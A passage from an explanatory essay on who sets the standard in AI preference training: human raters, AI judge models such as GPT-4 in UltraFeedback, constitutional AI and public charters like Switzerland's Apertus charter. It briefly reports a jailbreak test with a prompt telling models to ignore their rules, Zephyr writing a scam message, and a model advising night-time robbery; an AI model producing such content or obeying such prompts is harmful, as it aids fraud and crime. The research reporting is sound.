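At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied some 80% of the data. Anthropic reviewed their conversations and kept working with the people whose writing it found sophisticated and varied, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. The researchers' taste thus affected who supplied the standard.

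When Anthropic later compared judgements on about 320 pairs, its researchers and the workers agreed on only about 63%. Coin tosses would have given 50%. If the workers' job was to extend the researchers' judgement, this is a poor result. If they were there as evidence of what people find helpful, it suggests that the researchers would have made bad substitutes. Some of the workers' choices were plainly mistakes, though. They often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, because they seldom checked. (Other researchers have since audited what the pairs contain.)

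NVIDIA took nearly the opposite approach with HelpSteer3-Preference, which contains 40,476 comparisons. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters of scientific answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale and wrote a short justification, following detailed guidelines that NVIDIA has published.

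NVIDIA kept the three marks that agreed best. If those lay more than two points apart, it dropped the pair, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. Agreement among the remaining marks is very high (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect), partly because NVIDIA had removed the marks and pairs that disagreed most. The guidelines also told raters to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, such as a question from someone who feels depressed. These rules are sensible quality control for code or chemistry, but they also kept out many of the questions on which people's values differ.

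The choice of contractor may also have mattered. Scale AI's raters, who judged the English-language and coding tasks, usually expressed clear preferences, while Translated's, who judged the other languages, hedged more. Reward models trained on the two parts also differed. The English model picked the better of two concise answers 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% once the worse answer was made longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained their raters differently, but the two groups also worked on different prompts, so the cause isn't clear.

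### What human judgements cost

Few open projects could afford to copy NVIDIA. Lambert counts a contract of about $500,000 as small, and one that size typically brings weekly deliveries of data over six weeks. The team has to discard more of the data in early batches, while it and the vendor are still working out what they want, and it hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If its training code isn't ready by then, much of the money is wasted. Vendors have a limited supply of raters and favour large or famous customers, and some have delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

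The data also goes out of date. Preference training works best on answers written by the model being trained or a closely related one, so a team that builds a new model ideally needs new judgements. This makes old datasets less useful to other teams, even when the vendor's terms allowed the buyer to publish them.

Lambert found that no open model has fully open human data and methods. This seems right for current models, but taken literally it overlooks OpenAssistant, which published its rankings, guidelines, code and trained models in 2023. NVIDIA came close in 2025, when it released its data, guidelines and filtering rules. But it used them to further train Meta's Llama 3.3, and Meta has not released the preference data behind its own models.

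Asking the general public can be much cheaper. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Their pay came to about £16,000, before platform fees and the researchers' own time. A small project might raise that much, but the money would not buy specialists' work or anything near the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2.

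### Does it matter who is asked?

PRISM was designed to answer this question. Its participants were born in 75 countries and included samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each first described their background and values and wrote instructions for an ideal AI model. They then held up to six conversations with a pool of 21 language models: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated the answers without being told what a good one was, using a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

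Participants largely agreed that accuracy matters, but disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values. On average, they rated the importance of this at 54 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a wide spread. The ranking of the models also changed with the people and the topic. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. The Zephyr model did very well on controversial topics and poorly in unguided conversations. Some of this variation is noise, since random groups of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings.

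Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting one group choose a model for everybody. They drew groups from the American census-matched sample, let each pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the sample as a whole liked less. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the sample than mixed groups of 100. When 100 white participants chose, the average rating across the sample was higher than with a mixed group's choice, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel, even though its choice left people who weren't white worse off.

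Most people preferred another model even to the most popular one. When it was shown with three others picked at random, it was the favourite 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

This is good evidence that the choice of raters can change which finished model wins. It is weaker evidence about training, because Kirk and colleagues did not train a separate model on each group's ratings and compare the results. The participants all spoke English (the later Community Alignment dataset is multilingual) and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, despite the effort to recruit widely. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of participation "thin" because raters seldom share in the profits from the models they improve.

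### Opinions that the question creates

All these projects assume that raters have preferences to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often have none, especially on questions of value. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same survey question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. They seemed to have had no opinion and to have made one up when asked. Other people weigh real considerations, but only those that the question's wording brings to mind. Still others understand the question differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one rater and comforting to another.

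Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They also report that the typical participant was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs. Both figures can be true only if a minority of consistent raters supplied most of the pairs.

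They examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the exchanges were identical, and judged that 25 (57%) reflected no real preference. Because they had selected these cases for their conflicting scores, the 57% doesn't apply to ratings in general. The 25 cases make up less than 4% of the 683 pairs.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, consists of ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The overall figure, 240 inconsistent pairs out of 673, is less useful because more than half of the 673 involve prompts that differed in harmfulness, which a careful rater should have scored differently.

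The most consequential result is that raters who were more consistent than the median rated prompts as more harmful than the others did, by 13.2 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. (Their abstract gives the 13 points as the effect of removing these raters, but it is the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the average by only about half as much.) If inconsistency were only noise, it should not make ratings more lenient on average. Part of the gap may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

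Defenders of human feedback can answer that random marks do limited damage. In the grief example, 88% of raters preferred the religious reply. If one rater in five had instead chosen at random, the figure would have been about 80%, and the reward gap would have shrunk from 1.99 to 1.41. With $\lambda = 1$, the religious reply's share would have been 31% instead of 45%. The model still moves towards the majority's preference, but less strongly, and a smaller $\lambda$ would make up the difference. This works as long as the careless marks favour neither side. If careless raters tend to pick the longer reply, and religious replies run longer, their marks will favour religious replies. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that better statistical models could account for some such patterns, but think that a missing opinion and a badly worded question need different remedies.

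Another reply is that the evidence comes from an unusually hard task. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that giving an answer a numerical score takes more thought than choosing between two answers. Most preference training uses choices. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that a preference formed on the spot can be worth learning. Someone who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and a model can reasonably be trained on it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

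Their objection also doesn't justify returning the choice to developers because, as they say, it applies to the principles in a charter and to AI judges that stand in for human raters. An employee who decides how a model should console the bereaved may be making up their mind on the spot too. A project can check how stable its raters' preferences are by showing them a small share of the items twice. The most widely used preference datasets contain few such repeats, so nobody can run this check on them.

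## A stronger model's judgement can supply the standard

Few open projects can afford many human raters, and most have used a language model to judge answers instead. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the answers that formed about 271,000 preference pairs for its model Tülu 3. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this cost about $10,000, or less than four cents a pair. The human-data contract that Lambert considers small costs fifty times as much.

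AI feedback has advantages besides price. A judge model receives the same instructions for every pair. Anyone with the model and the instructions can repeat the work, or change a line of the instructions and run all the judgements again. OpenAssistant would have had to call back 13,500 volunteers to do that. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) add in *UltraFeedback* that AI feedback should improve as the judges become more capable.

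### Building UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is the dataset that made this approach common in open projects. Cui and colleagues, a team based at Tsinghua University in Beijing, built it in four steps:

1. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, which included conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and questions that invite common misconceptions. They did not set out to include prompts about safety.
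2. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4. Each model also received a principle to follow, such as admitting uncertainty, so that the answers would differ.
3. GPT-4 read the four answers side by side and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written description of what each score meant and gave a short reason for each one.
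4. Separately, GPT-4 read each answer on its own, wrote advice on how to improve it and gave it an overall score out of 10.

GPT-4 therefore marked some of its own answers. The GPT models scored highest on all four aspects, but they were also the strongest models in the pool, so this doesn't prove favouritism.

To test whether people agree with GPT-4, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, some from UltraFeedback and the rest from three test sets. Ties were allowed, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. Any two students agreed on 55% to 58% of the pairs, while GPT-4 agreed with each student on 59% to 61%, and with the majority of the three on 68.6%. By this measure GPT-4 was a slightly better guide to a student's choice than another student was, though three students are too few to represent the public.

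Like "helpful, honest and harmless", the four aspects don't determine how to reply to the grieving user, so GPT-4 uses its own judgement.

### From scores to pairs

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used these scores to train a chat model. They worked at Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. They started from Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, and first trained it to imitate about 200,000 dialogues written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then needed preference pairs, which they made without any rating by hand. For each pair, they say they chose the UltraFeedback answer with the highest mean score and rejected one of the other three at random. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs took a few hours on 16 graphics processors.

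On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which is ten times larger and learned from human comparisons, scored 6.86. But GPT-4 had also supplied the standard Zephyr learned, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and models trained on its own output.

They also left safety out of the project. When they asked Zephyr to write a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer. An invented set of scores shows how UltraFeedback's four aspects could encourage this:

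| | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the scam message | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Refuses | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.25 |

The refusal scores much lower on two aspects and can't make up the difference, because no aspect covers harm to the person who receives the message.

*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, offers some evidence that this happened. Its researchers rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with other models. Two general-purpose reward models picked the same winner as the dataset in 73.0% and 74.6% of cases, but a scorer trained to judge safety did so in only 45.2%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the result is better evidence that safety hardly counted in the labels than that GPT-4 preferred dangerous answers.

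The preferred answer also depends on which of the judge's scores a developer uses. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* presents a model that differs from Zephyr only in its preference pairs. Argilla, which makes software for checking such data, found hundreds of answers in Zephyr's training pairs that had the top overall score of 10 although GPT-4's written advice on them was scathing. Tunstall and colleagues had described choosing pairs by the mean of the four aspect scores, but the pairs were based on the overall score. When Argilla used the mean instead, with the same judge and answers, the chosen answer changed for about 30,000 of some 63,000 prompts, though faulty scores and ties may explain part of this.

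### Does another judge give another model?

For Tülu 3, Ai2 updated the UltraFeedback method and applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. GPT-4o scored four answers per prompt on the same four aspects. Ai2 labelled the answer with the highest mean score as chosen and picked the rejected answer from those with lower means. For some prompts, one of the answers came from the model that Ai2 was about to train.

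*Tulu 3* (2024) includes one of the few published tests of different judges. Ai2 had five models judge the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, trained a model on each set of judgements, and compared the results on 12 benchmarks:

| Judge | Weights | Average score | AlpacaEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 57.3 | 20.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 57.2 | 21.5 | 62.8 |
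| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 57.0 | 20.6 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 56.9 | 21.4 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 56.6 | 18.6 | 62.2 |

Ai2 chose GPT-4o as the judge Tülu 3 would learn from because it was easy to use, cheaper per request and fast. On this evidence, the choice of judge made little difference to the scores. But most of the benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, code or exact instructions, where competent judges should often agree. Scores varied more on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to open-ended requests. None of the tests would show whether a model trained on one judge's preferences mentions prayer more often than a model trained on another's.

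Ai2 also took the prompts from existing datasets, including NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, and replaced both the answers and the judgements with its own. The resulting models did better than those trained on the original data. This supports the method as a whole but not AI judges specifically, because the improvement may have come from the newer models that wrote the answers.

### Pairs without a judge

Ai2 dropped the judge from part of the process for its next generation of models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of fully open models, including Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. For each of 200,000 prompts, Ai2 took the chosen answer from Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model made by Alibaba, and the rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a far smaller model in the same family. Ai2 assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without having a person or model compare the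 two.

Some of the prompts came from earlier projects, including 32,778 from UltraFeedback and 1,762 from OpenAssistant. The dataset therefore includes questions from OpenAssistant's volunteers but not their rankings.

Ai2 made the change because the UltraFeedback method needs a varied pool of models, and few open models wrote out their reasoning. Training Olmo 3 to imitate more of Qwen3 32B's answers made it worse, but training it to prefer those same answers over much poorer ones improved it.

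Geng and colleagues had found this effect earlier and called it delta learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model on pairs of answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and one half that size, treating the larger model's answer as the better one. The trained model averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, against 63.0 with Tülu 3's own preference data, even though both Qwen models were weak compared with the models that wrote and judged the answers in that data. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. The difference was larger on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the model scored 62.4 with GPT-4o's labels and 57.7 with the size rule.

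What does such a pair reward, if nobody has said what makes an answer better? The Bradley–Terry formula gives an exact answer for an ideal case. Let $S(y)$ be the probability that the stronger model writes answer $y$ to a given prompt, and $W(y)$ the probability that the weaker one does. If someone sees two answers without labels, the odds that $y_1$ is the stronger model's are $S(y_1)W(y_2)$ to $S(y_2)W(y_1)$. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that $y_1$ wins are $e^{r(y_1)}$ to $e^{r(y_2)}$. With unlimited pairs, the two match when

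$$r(y) = \ln\frac{S(y)}{W(y)}$$

An answer gets a high reward if the stronger model is much more likely to write it than the weaker one is. This will often reward correct reasoning, but it will also reward any other habit that the stronger model has and the weaker one lacks.

Suppose, in the grief example, that the stronger model gives a religious reply 5% of the time and the weaker one 20%. The religious reply's reward is then 1.56 lower than the non-religious reply's. A model that starts at 10% and is trained with $\lambda = 1$ ends at 2.3%, less than half the stronger model's own rate, even though nobody has expressed a view on religion.

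Geng and colleagues showed the same kind of overshoot with a harmless feature, the number of bold headings in an answer. A Llama model initially averaged 5.9 per answer. They trained it on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, both fewer than usual for the model. It then averaged 81.1 and turned almost every word into a heading. Training it to imitate the three-heading answers instead reduced the average to 4.4, and training it on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the average almost unchanged at 6.1.

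A gap in size between the two models doesn't guarantee an improvement. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter relatives, the Tülu model got worse, perhaps because it learned to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pairs from various model combinations lowered a small OLMo 2 model's average benchmark score by 0.14 points.

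For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without lengthy reasoning, Ai2 combined the size rule with judged pairs and found that each added something.

### Giving the model a charter

A project can make its standard explicit by writing it down and having a model apply it. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) tried Anthropic's method on Mistral 7B. The team used prompts that Anthropic had collected to provoke bad answers, such as how to steal an iPhone from a shop. Mistral's model answered each prompt, criticised its answer under a principle from Anthropic's example constitution, and rewrote it. Each preference pair then had the rewrite as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. The team used half of about 42,600 examples for these pairs and half for supervised fine-tuning.

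The team then tried ten harmful requests on the trained model and on a baseline without the constitutional data. The trained model avoided undesirable content in all ten cases, and the baseline did so in five. With a well-known prompt that tells a model to ignore its rules, the trained model avoided such content in five cases and the baseline in one. The team found no significant loss of helpfulness. Ten requests are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large.

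Hugging Face also changed two principles and ran the process again so that the model would refuse with sarcasm or humour, in the style of xAI's assistant Grok. The new model kept most of its resistance to harmful requests and became sarcastic, though the team found one version too sarcastic.

The data did not always follow the charter, though. Under one principle, the model was supposed to reject criminal plans with a bit of humour. Asked whether morning or night was better for robbing a convenience store, it joked about the user's intelligence and then recommended night. The team also had to supply worked examples of criticism and revision. In one, a request for ideas to prank a boss counts as potentially harmful, which is stricter than the standard in many offices.

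According to Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, the model learned from UltraFeedback, and so from GPT-4's judgements, as well as from the charter. Anthropic had written the charter's principles. It acknowledged that the selection of principles in an early constitution for its own Claude models "reflects our own choices as designers". A project that copies such a list also adopts those choices.

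In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used charters to shape a model's whole manner rather than only its refusals. They gave three open-weight models 11 personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. Their method combines Constitutional AI with training on introspective texts that the model itself writes. They inferred each model's character from the choices it made and found clear changes across its behaviour. They report that the method worked better than standing instructions to the model or direct changes to its internal activity while it runs. The malevolent persona shows that the method works with bad charters as well as good ones. Maiya and colleagues released their code, so a small project can now write its own character description instead of using a company's.

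### An inherited standard

The main objection to AI feedback is that an open-source project gets its standard from a company it has no influence over. Publishing all of GPT-4's judgements doesn't solve this, because OpenAI doesn't release its own preference data.

A model trained on a stronger model's judgements also learns the judge's biases. Cui and colleagues warn that language models can favour an answer for its position, length or style. Individual biases partly cancel out in a large group of raters, but a single judge's biases affect the whole dataset. The judge's consistency is one of the method's attractions, but it makes this problem worse.

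AI judges from different companies don't always agree with each other or with people. Cui and colleagues compared their model, which was trained on UltraFeedback, with GPT-3.5 Turbo on up to 100 questions from one test set. GPT-4 preferred their model in 61.0% of cases and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet preferred it in 73.5%, but the majority of their human judges preferred it in only 46.3%. The human judges also declared more ties on that set than either AI judge did. On another set, the human judges preferred their model more often than either AI judge did.

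Defenders have a strong reply to worries about control, because projects no longer need a closed judge. Llama 3.1 405B did almost as well as GPT-4o in Ai2's test, and anyone with enough hardware can run the same copy for as long as they like. If the project also publishes its instructions, a critic can add harm to the four aspects UltraFeedback rates and see which verdicts change. Doing the same with human data would require a new round of hiring.

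Using a judge model from Meta or Alibaba does less to address worries about where the standards come from, since neither company has published more of its preference data than OpenAI has. Even a project that writes its own charter may depend on one of these models to interpret it, as the Swiss project Apertus did when it used Alibaba's Qwen as a judge.

Much of the reasoning that Olmo 3 Think first learned to imitate came from models by two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Ai2 removed examples that named other developers, contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". Such filters catch only the habits that somebody thought to look for, and Ai2 had to decide which political values to remove. Ai2 also filtered the chosen answers in the preference pairs for other models' identities and unsuitable topics, but it left the rejected answers unfiltered because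 a faulty answer can still provide a useful contrast.

A fully open judge model would let outsiders trace the standard back to the data the judge was trained on. Ai2's OLMo 2 is a candidate because its training data is public. But Ai2 built OLMo 2's preference data in nearly the same way as Tülu 3's, using another language model as the judge.

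## A political community should choose, by charter, consultation or law

The public doesn't elect a company's staff, its raters or the model it uses as a judge, but their standards affect everyone who uses the finished assistant. Some people therefore want a political community to set the standard by charter, public consultation or law.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel supplied much of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that people will continue to disagree about morality, so even a developer who had found the true moral theory would be imposing it on others who reasonably reject it. Gabriel looks instead for principles that people can accept despite their differences, and considers three ways to find them. The first is to look for values that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. The second is to ask what people would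 choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. The third is to combine people's actual views by voting or deliberation, using methods studied in social choice theory.

These methods can give different answers for the grieving user. Few views about consolation are shared by everyone. Someone behind the veil of ignorance, who doesn't know whether they will be the believer or the atheist, would probably want the model to look for signs of the mourner's faith before mentioning prayer. A vote could go to the larger group. But people who lose a fair vote have a reason to accept the result that they lack when a company's engineer picks the setting.

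In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to "sovereign" models, which a country builds for itself, using Denmark as their example. They argue that a national project has a democratic mandate no company can claim, and that without its own charter it would at best adopt the norms of the big commercial providers. They also acknowledge an old problem in political theory, that somebody must design the procedure before anyone has the authority to approve it. Whoever decides who takes part and how to settle disagreements is already making value judgements.

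They borrow a scale from the planner Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 ranked forms of public participation by how much power they give citizens. At the bottom, officials stage participation to approve decisions they have already made. In the middle, which Arnstein called tokenism, they inform or consult people but don't have to act on the answers. Citizens share or hold power only at the top. The scale is a good test for the projects below, since all of them involve the public in some way.

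### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public control of technology, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI should follow. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the process in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The organisers recruited a sample meant to reflect the country in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. The organisers removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant or duplicated.

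Polis sorts people who vote alike into groups, and here it found two. The organisers favoured statements with support in both. Roughly, the score they used multiplies the share who agree in one group by the share who agree in the other. Suppose 70% of participants belong to group A and 30% to group B, and they vote on two invented statements:

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Score |
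|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should offer prayer to the bereaved | 90% | 40% | 75% | 0.36 |
| The AI should ask the bereaved what would help | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

The second statement scores higher although fewer people support it. This scoring protects the smaller group from being outvoted on everything, but it also tends to remove the questions that divide people. Of the statements that failed because the groups disagreed, one would have put the common good above individual rights, and another would have put individual liberty above collective welfare. The final text does not settle which should come first, so the model's behaviour on such questions has to come from elsewhere in its training.

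The organisers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for a judge model, in the form "Choose the response that...". According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal study of these methods, this left 75 principles, which overlapped by about half with the constitution Anthropic's researchers had written. The public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

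Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of ability, and the public one showed less social bias. Huang and colleagues also found that the two had similar political leanings, and that on contentious topics the public model tended to reframe the matter positively, while the other tended to refuse. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* takes the results to point towards more democratic alignment. They show that public input needn't make a model worse, but a constitution written by one employee could also reduce bias, so the lower bias is not evidence of legitimacy. Legitimacy depends on the procedure, and participants voted before the organisers rewrote the statements, so nobody voted on the final wording.

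The vote also did not bind Anthropic. The company later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The exercise therefore counts as consultation on Arnstein's scale.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank answers to value-laden prompts, and compared their rankings with those its Model Spec implied. The rankings mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages of the Spec and postponed or rejected other changes. The participants influenced the Spec, but OpenAI decided which changes to make.

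### The wording people prefer and the wording models follow

When organisers turn public statements into principles, they also choose how to phrase them. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, studied whether phrasing matters. They collected 495 rules from sources that included Anthropic's constitution, the statements from the public exercise and a psychological theory of human values. They left out the finished public constitution because researchers had created it by modifying participants' statements. They then narrowed the rules to 185 principles.

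A small Llama model then applied each principle to 1,800 conversations in which a person had already chosen between two answers. It picked the same answer as the person 57.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Principles with positive wording ("most reliable") matched people's choices more often than those with negative wording ("least unreliable"). The odds of a match were 27% higher, so if a negative principle matched 56% of the time, a positive one would match about 62%. Principles about actions also matched slightly more often than principles about character.

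Training gave a different result. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained one model on Anthropic's 58 principles and another on a selection of 15, and had a judge compare their answers with those of the original model. On the whole, the trained models did best on principles about things to avoid, although the principle with the lowest score is also worded negatively. The model trained on all 58 won 63% of comparisons on not being aggressive but only 25% on putting humanity first. Averaged over every principle, each trained model won only about 46% of comparisons, so by this measure they followed the constitution slightly less well than the original model. They did much better than the original on separate safety tests, which suggests that a model can become safer without following the constitution more closely.

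This result comes from one small model and one judge. The American participants leaned towards positive wording, so if the result holds more widely, people may vote for the kind of sentence that models follow least reliably. More encouragingly for public charters, 15 principles worked about as well as 58, and far more citizens will read a short charter than a long one.

### Switzerland's charter

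The most developed national example is Apertus, a family of fully open models that two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the national supercomputing centre. The Swiss Confederation funded and supported the project, according to USI's *Apertus* (2025). Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues explain in *Apertus* (2025) that existing preference data and reward models generally don't reflect the values of a particular population. For contested topics, the project therefore wrote the Swiss AI Charter, which draws on constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and respect for several languages and cultures.

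The charter has 11 articles of three to nine clauses each. After drafting it, the researchers recruited 163 Swiss residents, through an online survey platform and a university laboratory, and showed them each article in full. They asked to what extent AI chatbots should follow it, with five possible answers from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". The table gives one requirement from each article and the share of all answers that were "always" or "usually" yes:

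| Article | One of its requirements | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | Put factual correctness above style | 93% |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning | Separate verified facts from opinion | 97% |
| 3. Respectful communication | Avoid taking sides too soon | 91% |
| 4. Preventing harm | Refuse dangerous requests | 98% |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | Avoid known harms before pursuing uncertain benefits | 93% |
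| 6. Professional boundaries | Give no licensed medical or legal advice | 88% |
| 7. Collective decisions | Prefer local solutions and careful steps | 88% |
| 8. Autonomy | Avoid paternalism | 91% |
| 9. Long-term orientation | Consider effects on later generations | 86% |
| 10. Human agency | Leave final decisions to humans | 91% |
| 11. AI identity | Claim no human emotions | 89% |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3%, excluding neutral answers. Their figures for the 11 articles average 96.4% on that basis, and about 91% with neutral answers included. The sample size is also uncertain, because they say they used only the 163 respondents (about 88%) who passed an attention check, but several entries in their results are 0.5%, which is less than one person in a group of that size. Approval was very high by any of these counts, and the researchers conclude that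 the charter captures shared Swiss values.

### What 97% approval shows

The survey is good evidence that few Swiss residents object to the charter, but much weaker evidence that they would have chosen it. Respondents saw finished articles with no rival versions, and each article combined several things for them to approve at once. Someone who likes consensus but distrusts the preference for gradual change could give only one answer for the whole of article 7.

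Approval also doesn't settle conflicts between articles. Suppose a healthy adult asks for a plan to fast for ten days. Article 4 favours caution, and article 8 favours respecting the person's choice. At least 88% of respondents must have approved of both, so a developer can't learn from their answers which article should take priority. Article 5 is meant to resolve such conflicts, but its clauses mostly describe how to weigh values and explain the result. A fairer test would have been to show people two answers to the fasting request and ask which they wanted.

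Respondents made only one comparison, in a second task where they ranked the articles by importance. They put knowledge and reasoning first by a wide margin, and also ranked preventing harm and human agency high. Collective decision-making came near the bottom, along with long-term orientation and resolving value conflicts. It is the article with the most recognisably Swiss content, including consensus and subsidiarity (leaving decisions to the most local level that can handle them). Respondents valued accuracy most, and people in most countries would probably rank it high too. In fact, under the charter's first clause, responses should be "helpful, harmless, and honest", the three criteria of Askell and colleagues.

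The survey ranks low on Arnstein's scale because the researchers asked for opinions on a text they had already written, though this doesn't make the charter a bad one. The project has said it plans to open the charter to other institutions and communities. For now, the charter reflects "our current view" of how AI models ought to behave, as the project's co-lead Schlag (2026) put it in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*.

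### How much of Apertus the charter shaped

The project applied the charter to only part of the training. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B first sorted the prompts by whether people with different ideologies would give substantially different answers. Its labels matched those of volunteers from the two universities on 73% of test items, while the volunteers were unanimous on only 52%. The final collection had 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones, about 16% of the total.

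An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the answers to the ordinary prompts. Its makers had trained it on 26 million preference pairs that people and AI selected together. The charter played no part in these scores, although one of the models that wrote candidate answers used a persona based on it.

For the controversial prompts, Qwen3-32B received the full charter, a question and an answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9 without reasoning or explaining. The researchers then averaged the nine possible ratings, weighting each by the probability Qwen gave it. If Qwen gave 6 a probability of 20%, 7 a probability of 50% and 8 a probability of 30%, the score was 7.1. Qwen then compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them.

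The training method compared each answer's result with those of ten answers by Apertus itself. The reward was the share of the ten that the answer equalled or beat, so one that equalled or beat eight got 0.8. As with preference pairs, an answer that broke the charter could still be rewarded if the others were worse.

The instructions for sorting prompts list conflicts between secular and religious moral views as a sign of controversy, but give a question about symptoms of depression as an example of low sensitivity. A message from someone whose mother has died could be classified either way. If Qwen classified it as ordinary, Skywork's reward model determined how Apertus should console the user, without using any Swiss principles.

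If Qwen classified it as controversial, the charter would still leave room for judgement. It calls for respect towards different world-views, which allows for prayer, and for a clear separation of fact from speculation, which counts against promising a reunion. Qwen had to weigh the two. The researchers checked Qwen's judgement with answers they had made progressively worse, for instance by adding errors, contradictions or typos. This is a sensible test of whether Qwen detects poor quality, but it can't show whether Qwen interprets neutrality as a Swiss reader would.

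### Apertus 1.5

The project released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), an announcement by the organisation that offers the model internationally, renames the charter the Apertus Charter. Neither this announcement nor the developers' statement, EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), mentions any change to the text or any public revision. The technical report of October 2026 still refers readers to the 2025 paper for the charter.

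The project did change how it trains with the charter. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a new final stage of training. The model answers a prompt, and another Qwen model reads the answer alongside the charter and writes advice on how to follow the charter more closely. The researchers compute how probable each word of the answer would have been if the prompt had included the advice. They then train the model towards those probabilities without the advice, so that it answers as if it had been given the advice. They used 8,354 prompts about safety.

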